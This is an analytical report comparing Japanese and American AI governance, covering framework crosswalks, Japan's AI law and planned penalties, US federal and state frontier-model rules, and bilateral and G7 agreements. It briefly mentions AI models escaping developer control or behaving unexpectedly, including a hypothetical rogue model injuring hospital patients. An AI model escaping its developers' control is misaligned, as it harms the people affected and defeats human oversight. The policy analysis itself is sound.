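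The crosswalks do not require an American agency to accept an assessment written for Japan, or a Japanese ministry to accept one based on the AI RMF. *Crosswalk 2* lists no differences in its "Legal and Regulatory" row, but that row matches advice about dealing with legal requirements, not the requirements themselves. NIST and Japan AISI have produced something like the table of matching clauses in the helmet example, but no agreement to use the same test record.

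The table is becoming outdated even as an index, because it refers to the April 2024 edition of the Guidelines, which the Japanese government revised in March 2025 and again on March 31, 2026. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026), which described the second revision, version 1.2, as the latest in July 2026, says it takes account of recent technology and business practice. The firm adds that a draft user's manual and a chatbot to help companies apply the Guidelines are under consideration.

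On the US side, version 1.0 of the AI RMF is still in use, but NIST is revising it. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also lists newer work, including an April 2026 concept note on AI in critical infrastructure. The agency has also renamed its main AI page. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), last edited on September 30, 2026, still lists the framework under its old name.

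The White House's instructions could undo some of the matching. Both documents now call for diversity among the people who assess AI risks, and the crosswalk has a row for this. Another row covers environmental impact and notes no differences. If NIST deletes the American passages cited in those rows, the Japanese passages will have no counterpart. The Guidelines also ask companies to act against disinformation, which is close to a subject that NIST has to remove. For now, a company using *Crosswalk 2* should check every Japanese reference against version 1.2, and it will have to check the American references too once NIST finishes its revision.

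## What the law requires in Japan and the United States

The two countries' AI laws are harder to match than their voluntary guidance. As of December 2026, Japan has one national AI law, which contains no penalties, and the government is drafting a bill to add some. The United States has no general federal AI law, so Japan has no single American regime to match. Federal officials nonetheless forced a company to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, and three states have passed binding laws for frontier developers.

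### Japan's AI law of 2025

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI law on May 28, 2025, and it took full effect on September 1. The law does not require developers of advanced AI to notify or report to the government, although a team from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had outlined a stricter bill with those duties in February 2024. CSIS suggests that the party wanted the bill mainly to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble around the world.

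Most of the 28 articles in Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) instruct the government. According to Japanese Law Translation's English text, they set up an AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every other minister, and require it to draft a national plan. The law firm One Asia Lawyers (2026) counts only one article that is really addressed to companies.

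Article 7 of Japan's AI law covers any business that develops, provides or uses AI. These businesses should try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Cooperation is a legal duty, but the law does not define it, set a deadline for it or punish a company that refuses.

Article 16 is the government's main tool against harmful AI. Officials collect information on how people develop and use AI, and analyse cases in which improper use has infringed citizens' rights. They can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". If fraudsters used a voice-cloning service to imitate people's relatives, for example, officials could ask the company how it checks that customers have permission to copy a voice, and advise it to check more carefully. The AI law would give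 officials no way to make the company answer, though the fraud itself would still be a crime under other laws.

This weakness has already caused problems in government inquiries under Article 16. Some companies did not cooperate, according to an official outline of November 2026 described by the news site 日本時事新聞. The outline does not name the companies. Some government advisers also pointed out that Article 16 assumes an infringement has already happened, the same site reported in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). They asked whether officials should be able to demand a report when harm is only likely.

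Under Article 13 the government must also write guidelines in line with international norms. The Strategic Headquarters adopted them on December 19, 2025, to encourage voluntary action by everyone from ministries to ordinary citizens. In March 2026 Japan's health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to pass them on to its members. These guidelines are separate from the more detailed AI Guidelines for Business.

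The law does not mention foreign companies, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* reports that discussions in the Diet made clear that it should apply to them too. This has placed little burden on them so far, but it would matter much more if the law had penalties.

Japan has binding rules for particular industries. According to CSIS, the government has considered changing existing regulations in areas such as finance, medical care and self-driving vehicles, and in some cases has done so. For the banks and drugmakers in the business councils, these rules probably matter more from day to day than the AI law does.

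### The Basic Plan and its early revision

On December 23, 2025, Japan's cabinet adopted the AI Basic Plan that the law requires, and it replaced the plan less than seven months later. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which relays a Jiji Press report, says that in the June 2026 draft revision the government had in mind the growing risk of cyberattacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

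The new version, the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dates from July 14. The government still wants Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world", and most of the plan is about spreading AI through industry and public services. But it gives more attention to agentic AI, meaning systems that plan, act, check the results and try again. The Cabinet Office worries that one malfunction could set off others, that nobody will know who is responsible for an agent's actions, and that agents could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems on their own.

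In response, the plan directs ministries to carry out Article 16 inquiries more quickly, keep reviewing the AI law, and strengthen Japan AISI by hiring technical staff, building test facilities and making sure its findings reach the officials who write rules. The plan places no duties on companies, but the commitment to review the law could lead to binding rules.

The Cabinet Office also wants Japan to avoid "excessive dependence on any particular country or company" for its AI. A month before it published the plan, an American export control showed one way such dependence could hurt foreign customers. The plan does not mention the export control, so the control may not have influenced it.

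### Asking companies what they trained on

On August 25, 2026, the Japanese government adopted the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, which asks companies offering generative AI to disclose what they trained it on and how they protect intellectual property. The code applies to developers and to companies that build generative AI into their own services, including foreign companies if people in Japan can use their systems. It exempts research that does not lead to a public service, many systems that a company builds for internal use from its own data, and systems very unlikely to produce infringing content.

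A company that accepts the code publishes a summary on its website. The summary covers the model's design, the training method, the types of data and the names of the crawlers, the programs that collected data from the web. The company also explains whether its crawlers respect paywalls and the instructions that website owners leave for them, and what it does to avoid pirate sites. It should update this information once a year.

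Another principle helps people who are in a legal dispute over their work, or preparing for one. An illustrator who suspects that a company copied her drawings could give the company her website address and ask whether it appears in the training data. The company should answer if it can easily check. She could not normally ask whether the data contains a particular drawing, which may be what she most needs to know.

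The code is not legally binding and works by "comply or explain", a method the Cabinet Office borrowed from corporate governance. A company may skip a principle if it gives its reasons, and it never has to reveal trade secrets or sensitive security information. The Cabinet Office will publish a list of the companies that notify it, but will not check what they write. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026) adds that a company may accept only part of the code. The method puts the least pressure on the most secretive companies, because a company that does not accept the code at all has nothing to explain.

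California has a binding rule on the same subject, AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. A company could probably reuse much of that summary in Japan. Such reuse is close to what the councils mean by interoperability, although it doesn't require either government to recognise the other's rules.

### The review that began in October 2026

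Two weeks after the business councils' conference in Washington, Japan's new AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council held its first meeting. Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara chairs the council with Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for AI and digital reform. According to 日本時事新聞, Kihara told Furukawa to review the AI law and related laws and to strengthen Japan AISI. The council's ten outside experts include the chairman of IBM Japan, whose American parent belongs to USJBC.

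The council's agenda is mostly about removing obstacles to AI. Members are to consider, for example, which tasks the law should still reserve for licensed professionals and who is bound by a contract that an AI agent makes. The agenda also covers the possibility that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves, and whether the government needs a way to track what advanced AI can do.

Kihara wanted three other subjects settled by the end of the year and left AI governance until after the New Year. The minutes, which the same site covered in *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026), show that the government hopes to include the remaining subjects in a decision around June 2027. Work on the AI law has gone faster. A separate seven-person working group, with one member from Keidanren, met on October 28 and had a draft of new legal duties by November 11.

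The working group's staff divided AI systems by capability and by type of risk. They proposed new legal duties only for highly capable systems that pose one of a few specific risks, and left everything else to existing laws and guidelines. A November 18 outline describes those risks as misuse in cyberattacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that causes serious disruption.

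Under that outline, companies that provide such systems would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer the government's requests for information. The government could recommend further measures and then order them. Japan AISI would get a larger role.

The penalties would be indirect. A company that offered a powerful model with weak protection against hackers who want help with an attack would risk a penalty only if it refused to report to the government or defied an instruction to improve. The weak protection itself would not break a criminal rule. This gives honest companies a chance to correct mistakes, and they do not have to guess how much protection is enough. But the government has to notice the problem first, and a serious attack may happen before it does. At the October meeting, some members suggested considering emergency orders and direct penalties when public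 safety is at stake.

Under the outline, the duties would cover a company only if its system is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan already use it to some extent. Foreign providers would be covered on the same terms as Japanese ones. Companies that only build another firm's model into their products would probably not have the same duties, because the working group thinks the original provider is better placed to make the model safe. A Japanese bank that used an American model to answer customers' questions would be in this position.

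Japan is therefore moving towards rules that depend on what a model can do, which is roughly how the American state laws work, but it has not chosen a threshold. The group's papers compared the European Union's figure of 10²⁵ operations of training compute with the 10²⁶ used in California and other states. One member commented that developers will need less compute in future, so the government should also test capability directly.

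### What AI companies told the working group

On November 11 the group heard from NTT, Sakana AI, SB Intuitions, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic supported binding rules and government oversight for the most advanced developers because it considers voluntary efforts insufficient. It wanted each model evaluation and report to count in several countries, and proposed that a company's report under the Hiroshima AI Process count towards its legal reporting duty in Japan. Anthropic, which does not belong to the business councils, made a more specific request for interoperability than any they had made by 2025.

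Google, which is a member, warned against a rigid approach and asked Japan not to impose duties before a model's release. It thought any duty to report incidents should fit with Japan's existing cyberattack reporting and apply mainly to cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that Japanese companies would bear most of the burden if the government could not enforce the rules abroad.

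The outline reflects several of these requests. The group wants the new duties to be consistent with foreign rules, partly to limit the cost for companies that operate worldwide. It also wants to protect trade secrets and avoid asking companies for the same report under two laws. But the outline does not name any foreign report that Japan would accept.

On November 27 the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill, which would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). The government wants to finish the bill soon and submit it to the Diet. Jiji gave no amounts for the penalties, but Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026) reported fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies that disobey orders, up to a year in prison for individuals, and on-site inspections.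 These figures come from a small technology news site and could change before the bill reaches the Diet.

The government also plans to review more than 16,000 laws and regulations to allow wider use of AI, according to *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026). The review is compatible with the new duties, because the duties would fall on a small number of advanced AI providers and the review is meant to help everyone else use what those providers sell.

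### The federal turn in Washington

In January 2025 the US government moved away from regulation. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Three days later, he issued a new order calling for a plan to strengthen American leadership in AI. In February Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. CSIS notes that several other governments were also turning towards innovation at the time.

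For more than a year, the federal government mainly left developers of frontier models alone. Then in June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. Early access lets officials test, for example, whether a model can break into computer networks. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

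On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls normally keep sensitive goods and technology from reaching foreign buyers. Violating them can be a crime, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic was able to restore the models on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

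An analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the result a licensing system in practice. That is reasonable, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks has a strong reason to ask officials for approval before a release, even if the order calls this voluntary.

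Still, one forced withdrawal and one request do not amount to a regular system. Applicants for an ordinary licence can usually find out what the tests are, how long a decision should take and how to appeal, but developers had little public information of this kind. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

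The secrecy makes the federal practice very hard for Japan to match. Japanese officials could write a similar rule about access before release, but they could not tell whether a test by Japan AISI would satisfy the US government. An American export control can also interrupt a service that Japanese companies and hospitals depend on, and a common risk assessment would not protect them from that.

### California, New York and Illinois

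State governments have taken a different approach. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

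A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

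Parts of SB 53 would help with interoperability. A large developer has to explain how it takes national and international standards into account, so it could use work already done under the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. California can also let companies meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule, if the state finds that rule at least as strict. That option does not cover foreign rules, so a report to the Japanese government could not replace one to California.

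New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could be more useful to foreign regulators than a company's own description of its practices, provided the regulators could see the results and trusted the auditor.

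The fines in California and New York are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and far less for the largest developers. Publicity and the risk of lawsuits may worry these companies more. The federal government's action in June, which came without a new AI law, was probably a much greater threat to Anthropic's business than any of these fines would have been.

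### Attempts to override the states

The White House and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1.

President Trump tried another method in December 2025, when he signed an executive order on state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too burdensome. The order also threatened some states' access to federal broadband money and called for a proposal to Congress for a national framework. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it.

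Neither effort had stopped the main state laws by November 2026. California's was in force, Illinois had passed its law after the president's order, and New York was registering developers. A court ruling or a new federal law might still remove the rules that Japanese officials had tried to match.

### The rules side by side

The table omits Japan's Basic Plan, which gives duties to ministries, not companies. For Illinois, it lists only the basic terms and the audit duty, which distinguishes that state's law. Dashes mark omitted details.

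| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Reporting deadline | Maximum penalty | Start | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: AI law | Developing, providing or using AI in business | Cooperate with government measures | None | None | June 2025; in full September 1, 2025 | Binding, but without penalties |
| Japan: disclosure principles | Offering generative AI to the public in Japan | Disclose training data and methods, or explain why not | None; yearly update | None | August 25, 2026 | Voluntary |
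| Japan: planned changes to the AI law | High capability and some use in Japan; threshold undecided | Take safety measures; report serious harm; obey orders | Undecided | Reported as 100 million yen, or a year in prison for individuals | Bill not yet in the Diet | Binding if passed |
| US: June 2026 executive order | Most advanced models | Give the government access before release | Up to 30 days before release | None | June 2026 | Voluntary on paper |
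| US: export controls | Commerce Department decision | Stop supplying the controlled technology or get permission | None | $1 million; 20 years in prison for individuals | Used against Anthropic on June 12, 2026 | Binding |
| California: SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety framework and model reports; report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Binding |
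| New York: RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish safety framework; report incidents | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation | January 1, 2027 | Binding |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | — | — | Start of 2027 | Binding |

On paper, Japan's planned law is closer to the US state laws than to federal policy. Japan and the states want providers of the most capable models to take safety measures and report serious harm. The federal government wants to see models before their release. Google asked Japan not to require this.

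Suppose that in February 2027 a large American developer loses control of a frontier model, and the model disrupts hospital equipment in Tokyo and Los Angeles and injures patients. If the case met the definitions of a critical safety incident in both New York and California, the company would have 72 hours to report it to New York and at most 15 days to report it to California. Under Japan's current law, Japanese officials could ask the company what had happened but could not punish it for refusing to answer, though the planned changes would allow them to.

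Much of the information in those reports would be the same, so a common form would save work and might help officials in both countries respond faster. But Japan could not arrange this with the federal government alone, because the American reports go to state agencies in California and New York, which would also have to accept the form.

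## The joint statement of October 2026

The business councils addressed their October 2026 statement to the two national governments, although the binding American rules for frontier developers come from the states. They called for interoperable AI governance, joint research, more electricity for AI and better security for digital infrastructure.

### What the companies ratified

The 63rd U.S.-Japan Business Conference took place in Washington on October 6 and 7, 2026, under the theme "Allied for Growth: Driving the Next Era of the U.S.-Japan Economic Partnership". According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary of the resulting statement, the councils want the governments to speed up investment in each other's economies, cooperate more on AI and other advanced technologies, strengthen supply chains, and pursue "regulatory harmonization and permitting reforms" that support sustainable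 growth.

AI was less prominent in the 2025 general statement of the U.S.-Japan Business Council and Japan-U.S. Business Council, where none of the three headings named it. The change suggests that AI had become more important to the members, though the Chamber's summary of the 2026 statement may not follow its headings exactly.

The companies also sounded more confident. The Chamber describes "a period of strong commercial momentum and strategic alignment", whereas in 2025 the Japanese chair had told reporters of a "sense of danger". But RYT9 reports that business leaders wanted a transparent, predictable and rules-based framework for trade and investment so they could plan for the long term. They had demanded much the same in 2025, so they probably still worried about sudden changes in policy.

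The Chamber does not name the 130 companies that ratified the statement. The American council had 64 members in August, so at least half of the companies were probably Japanese. They ratified the statement as a whole, so their number is not a measure of how many cared about AI governance. A drugmaker, for example, might have signed mainly to support faster approval of medicines.

The five annexes cover the same sectors as in 2025, and the Chamber's announcement lists only their titles. The healthcare and finance annexes could matter as much as the digital economy annex to members that use AI under the supervision of a health or banking regulator.

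### The request on AI governance

According to RYT9, the councils asked both governments for AI governance frameworks that are interoperable, vary with the level of risk and type of use, and rest on shared international standards. RYT9 presents this as a leading example of measures the councils think would multiply economic growth. Their 2023 request for interoperability began with a list of social risks. The emphasis seems to have moved from preventing harm to helping business, although a short news report could easily have left out a passage about harm.

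RYT9 published its report in Thai, so the English wording of the statement may differ. The report's opening sentence gives the councils' aim as making the two countries' approaches to AI governance consistent, which could mean harmonisation. A later, more detailed passage describes frameworks that can work together, which is closer to interoperability and to what the councils requested in 2023.

The parts of the request depend on one another. For example, a company might sell hospitals in both countries one AI system that books appointments and another that looks for broken bones in X-rays. Under rules based on risk and use, the company would have few duties for the booking system and many for the X-ray system. With a shared standard for testing medical AI, it could test the X-ray system once and record the results in a form officials in both countries understood. If the frameworks were interoperable,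 each regulator would accept that record as evidence and then make its own decision.

A shared standard sets out how to test a system, but the governments also have to agree on which systems need testing. Japanese officials might decide that the booking system is high-risk because a wrongly cancelled appointment could delay cancer treatment, while American officials treat it as ordinary office software. The company would then need a full set of tests for Japan that nobody in the United States had asked for.

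Neither the Chamber's summary nor RYT9's report names a standard, a body to choose one or a deadline. Both frameworks the councils proposed in 2023 were national documents. If the councils now mean "international" literally, ISO/IEC 42001 would qualify but the AI RMF would not. The governments would still need other standards for testing whether the X-ray system finds broken bones.

The 2026 request is more specific than the call for "risk-aware" AI development that The Japan Times reported in 2025. As in 2023, the councils described the rules they wanted from governments, but they now asked that the rules depend on how AI is used as well as on its risk.

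The addition is somewhat at odds with the American council's 2021 argument that the same use of AI can be riskier at one business than at another. The councils may have listed risk and use separately for this reason, but a rule that accounts for both is harder to write and would make it harder for a company to predict its duties.

### Research, power and security

The councils' other AI requests would cost the governments more or require more building. They asked the governments to support joint research and development, but RYT9 mentions no budget or field, though the councils named the fields in 2024.

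The councils also called on the governments to develop future energy sources to meet AI's growing demand for electricity, and to help companies obtain the energy they need. In 2023 they had addressed this demand mainly by asking for AI systems and chips that use less power. The permitting reforms in the Chamber's summary might also help, since power plants, transmission lines and data centres all need official approval, but the Chamber does not connect the reforms to AI.

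Many members would profit directly from a larger power supply because it would let them sell more of their products. They include energy companies such as Chevron and JERA, as well as chipmakers whose sales depend on new data centres. Common governance, by comparison, would save some of these companies paperwork.

The request for more secure digital infrastructure continues work from the 2025 digital economy annex by the U.S.-Japan Business Council and Japan-U.S. Business Council, which had separate headings for cybersecurity, "resilient and reliable" communications infrastructure, and trusted AI. By October 2026, security and AI were harder to separate. Japan's government had revised its national AI plan that summer with AI-enabled cyberattacks in mind.

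Governments could accept most of what the councils wanted on AI, and act on research, power and security, without agreeing on any common rules to govern it.

### What the chairs said

According to RYT9, David Goeckeler said at the press conference that AI was developing faster than earlier technologies had, so a call for more discussion and cooperation between Japan and the United States was unavoidable. That speed is a good reason for officials to talk often, but it does not favour one kind of rule over another. It may be a reason not to rely on international standards, which usually take years to write.

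Goeckeler also said the two countries' relationship was based on more than immediate interests that change with circumstances, and stressed the need for close communication between their businesses. Makoto Takashima, who co-chaired the conference, called the economic partnership a foundation for global growth and stability. RYT9 reports no remark by Takashima on AI.

According to IANS's *US, Japan deepen technology partnership* (2026), the State Department released a joint statement on October 5, before the conference opened. In it, the United States and Japan committed to closer dialogue on AI and to working towards best practices for industry standards.

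## What the two governments have agreed, October 2025 to December 2026

When the companies met in Washington, their governments had already accepted part of the request. In October 2025 Japan and the United States agreed to encourage interoperability in AI, and over the next year or so they signed or joined several more documents on AI. Most of these are about supply chains, exports and research. Neither government appears to have promised in any of them to change a rule or accept the other's tests.

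### The Technology Prosperity Deal

On October 28, 2025, Kimi Onoda, then Japan's minister for science and technology policy, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed the Technology Prosperity Deal in Tokyo. The five-page text, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), lists eight areas of work on AI and also covers telecommunications, drug supply chains, quantum technology, fusion and space.

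One of the eight is close to what the councils requested in 2023. The governments intend to promote mutual understanding of their AI guidelines and frameworks, with the goal of "harmonizing practices as applicable to encourage interoperability". Harmonisation is therefore a goal rather than an undertaking, and "as applicable" lets each side decide that a practice does not apply to it.

The clause also covers guidelines and frameworks, not laws. NIST and Japan AISI had already compared the main American and Japanese guidance in their 2024 crosswalks. The obvious next step would be for both governments to accept the same test for bias, for example. The memorandum names no such test and sets no deadline for choosing one.

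In another of the eight areas, Japan AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, are to work towards best practices in standards and in metrology, the science of measurement. Interoperability depends on this work. Suppose two laboratories each send the same chatbot the same 1,000 requests for help with a crime, and each time it refuses 900, partly answers 60 and fully answers 40. A laboratory that counts only full answers as failures reports a failure rate of 4 percent, while one that also counts partial answers reports 10 percent. With a shared method, both would report the same figure, and each government could still set its own limit.

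The rest of the AI section is mostly about selling and protecting technology. The governments want to export Japanese and American AI together, from chips to applications, and to rigorously enforce their existing controls on sensitive technology. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) puts coordinated exports first and describes the two institutes' work as a "refocus" on metrology and standards. The governments also promised to advance "pro-innovation" policy frameworks, but wrote nothing about basing rules on risk or use. The standards they mention are industry standards, whereas the councils wanted international ones.

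The memorandum is not legally binding and commits no money. Either government can leave it, but must give 180 days' notice if the two cannot agree on a date. An outside expert told the American Institute of Physics that new cooperation might have to pass through each country's full proposal and review process, so tangible results could take years. That warning applies most directly to joint research. Comparing two sets of guidelines should be quicker, since officials have already done it once.

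The software industry considered the matter unsettled, and BSA requested interoperable approaches less than four months after the signing.

### Pax Silica and the AI opportunity statement

The next agreements covered the materials, factories and networks behind AI. In the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025), signed on December 11, Japan welcomed and supported Pax Silica, an American initiative to build supply chains among trusted countries. The name refers to silica, the raw material for computer chips. Seven countries, including Japan, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on December 12, according to The Korea Times (2025).

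The signatories want to cooperate on everything from refining minerals to frontier models, and to protect one another's industries from dumping and other unfair competition. They recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential", but do not say what makes an AI system trustworthy or who should check that it is. They also see a need to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each country keeps its own policies.

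Japan and 34 other countries and regions signed a statement at the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. The first of the three priorities in the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation". The governments support policies that advance technology and attract investment, and they want start-ups, workers and others to be able to "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". The other priorities are cooperation on supply chains and help for private industry.

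MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) says the signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The declaration's own wording is weaker, since the governments "support", "aim" and "seek", and it never mentions strict regulation. A government could sign it and still write demanding rules for dangerous systems, arguing that people will not use AI they cannot trust. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the European Union among the consortium's members, and the EU has one of the world's strictest AI laws.

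The statement therefore does not prevent Japan from adding penalties to its AI law, as it now plans to do. But opponents of the bill could quote the phrase "pro-growth regulatory environment" against it, and an American official might too.

The US government's conduct that month is a reason not to read too much into the phrase. When The National reported the signing on June 25, the Commerce Department's export controls were still keeping two of Anthropic's models off the market.

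### The progress statement of October 5, 2026

Kratsios met Onoda's successor, Toshiharu Furukawa, in Kyoto on October 4, 2026 to review the first year of the Technology Prosperity Deal. In their joint statement, which the State Department released the next day, the two governments promised "enhanced dialogue" on AI and work towards best practices for industry standards. They also promised to work towards a secure environment for innovation, according to IANS.

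Much of this repeats the memorandum. In October 2025 the governments planned to work towards best practices in standards, and they were still doing so a year later. IANS reports no agreed standard or test method, and no expected date for either. It also does not mention the earlier goal of interoperability. The full statement may still include that goal, but the governments would probably have publicized any results.

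Drug regulators seem to have got further than AI regulators. American and Japanese officials have set up a platform for sharing information on advanced pharmaceutical manufacturing, IANS reports. A platform of this kind gives regulators a regular way to compare their rules, though it does not make either country accept the other's approvals. IANS describes nothing similar for AI.

The governments also agreed to promote trusted AI and a "pro-innovation regulatory environment" across the Indo-Pacific. In effect, they plan to recommend an approach to other countries before they have finished making their own rules compatible. The United States reaffirmed the $20 million it had announced at the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, and Japan said it intended to match this, which would bring the total to $40 million.

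Another new item is "physical SI" (short for "super intelligence"), the governments' name for AI that works through robots and other machines. The two countries plan to combine American models with Japanese hardware, robot manufacturing and factory data. They will exchange visits, run joint research programmes and competitions, and map the supply chains. A robot arm controlled by an American model would be a good test of interoperability, because it can injure people and a manufacturer would want to sell it in both countries. But IANS does not list safety rules for such machines among the activities.

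In June the US Department of Energy and Japan's science ministry announced a research partnership under the Genesis Mission, President Trump's programme for using AI in science. The two countries plan to spend $1 billion over five years, split equally, according to the department's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. That is 25 times the sum for the Indo-Pacific, though the money depends on future budgets. By October, 11 joint teams had started work on subjects such as fusion, new materials and autonomous laboratories.

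At a summit in March, the two countries had also highlighted joint work on computer design by Argonne National Laboratory, Nvidia, Fujitsu and the Japanese research institute RIKEN, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026). On October 2 they extended their 1988 agreement on scientific cooperation indefinitely. So the councils' request five days later for joint research on AI was a request to expand work the governments already funded.

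### Why the statement calls AI "super intelligence"

In the October 5 statement, "superintelligence" is the American government's new name for AI, though researchers usually reserve the word for AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. President Trump announced the change in a speech to the United Nations in September 2026. Then, on September 25, the White House said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ITmedia NEWS's *トランプ大統領と習主席、AIを「超知能（SI）」と呼ぶことで合意 「米中SI対話」も創設* (2026) reports.

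The new name also appears in the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science, which the United States and 16 other countries endorsed on October 4, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Nothing in these reports suggests that Japan and the United States have agreed on special rules for machines more intelligent than people. The councils' statement still uses "AI", as does Japan's law.

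Trump and Xi also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and agreed to create a channel for contacting each other's countries about AI incidents. The channel has a more definite purpose than the "enhanced dialogue" with Japan, and is more specific than any arrangement on AI incidents that the United States announced with Japan in the same fortnight. Japan may need a special channel less than China, the main US rival, because allies have many other ways to reach each other quickly.

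### The G7 ministers' statement of October 20

Two weeks after the business conference, the G7's digital ministers met online to discuss frontier AI and the protection of young people on the internet. France chaired the meeting, and the United States and Japan took part. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the chair's statement in detail, based on the Japanese government's translation.

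The ministers were concerned about two groups of risks. One comes from the models themselves and includes cybersecurity flaws and unexpected behaviour that could lead to a loss of human control. The other comes from people who might use the models for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Japan's working group on AI law singled out much the same risks a few weeks later.

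According to the chair's statement, G7 members need a coordinated and converging approach to understanding and identifying the risks and incidents connected with frontier models, and to sharing information about them. No other 2026 document comes as close to aligning how the two countries govern AI. The ministers also discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before they release a model. This is a sensitive subject for companies such as Google, which asked Japan in November not to impose duties before release.

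But the ministers discussed those measures without adopting a list of them, and they expect developers to cooperate voluntarily. A chair's statement is also weaker than a joint declaration, because it is the host's account of the meeting. Officials who shared information could warn each other sooner about a dangerous model, but its developer would still have to file separately with each authority that required a report.

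The ministers looked to existing work by bodies such as ISO and the OECD, and to the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process. Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, called the Hiroshima process a common foundation for international AI governance and wanted it to respond quickly to new risks. Japan has an obvious interest in this because it began the process, but companies would also benefit if governments built on a questionnaire that many firms already answer.

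The G7 might also set up a high-level group to coordinate its response to serious, fast-moving events, though this is only an option so far. That work is now divided among four groups, for digital policy, cybersecurity agencies, financial regulators and foreign ministries.

### The Indo-Pacific pledge and the San Francisco Declaration

On October 31 the foreign ministers of the Quad (Japan, the United States, Australia and India) met in Atlanta and announced more than $85 million to help people in the Indo-Pacific access reliable AI services. Jiji Press's *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026) does not break the sum down by country or say whether it includes the $40 million from earlier that month, so adding the two could count some of the money twice.

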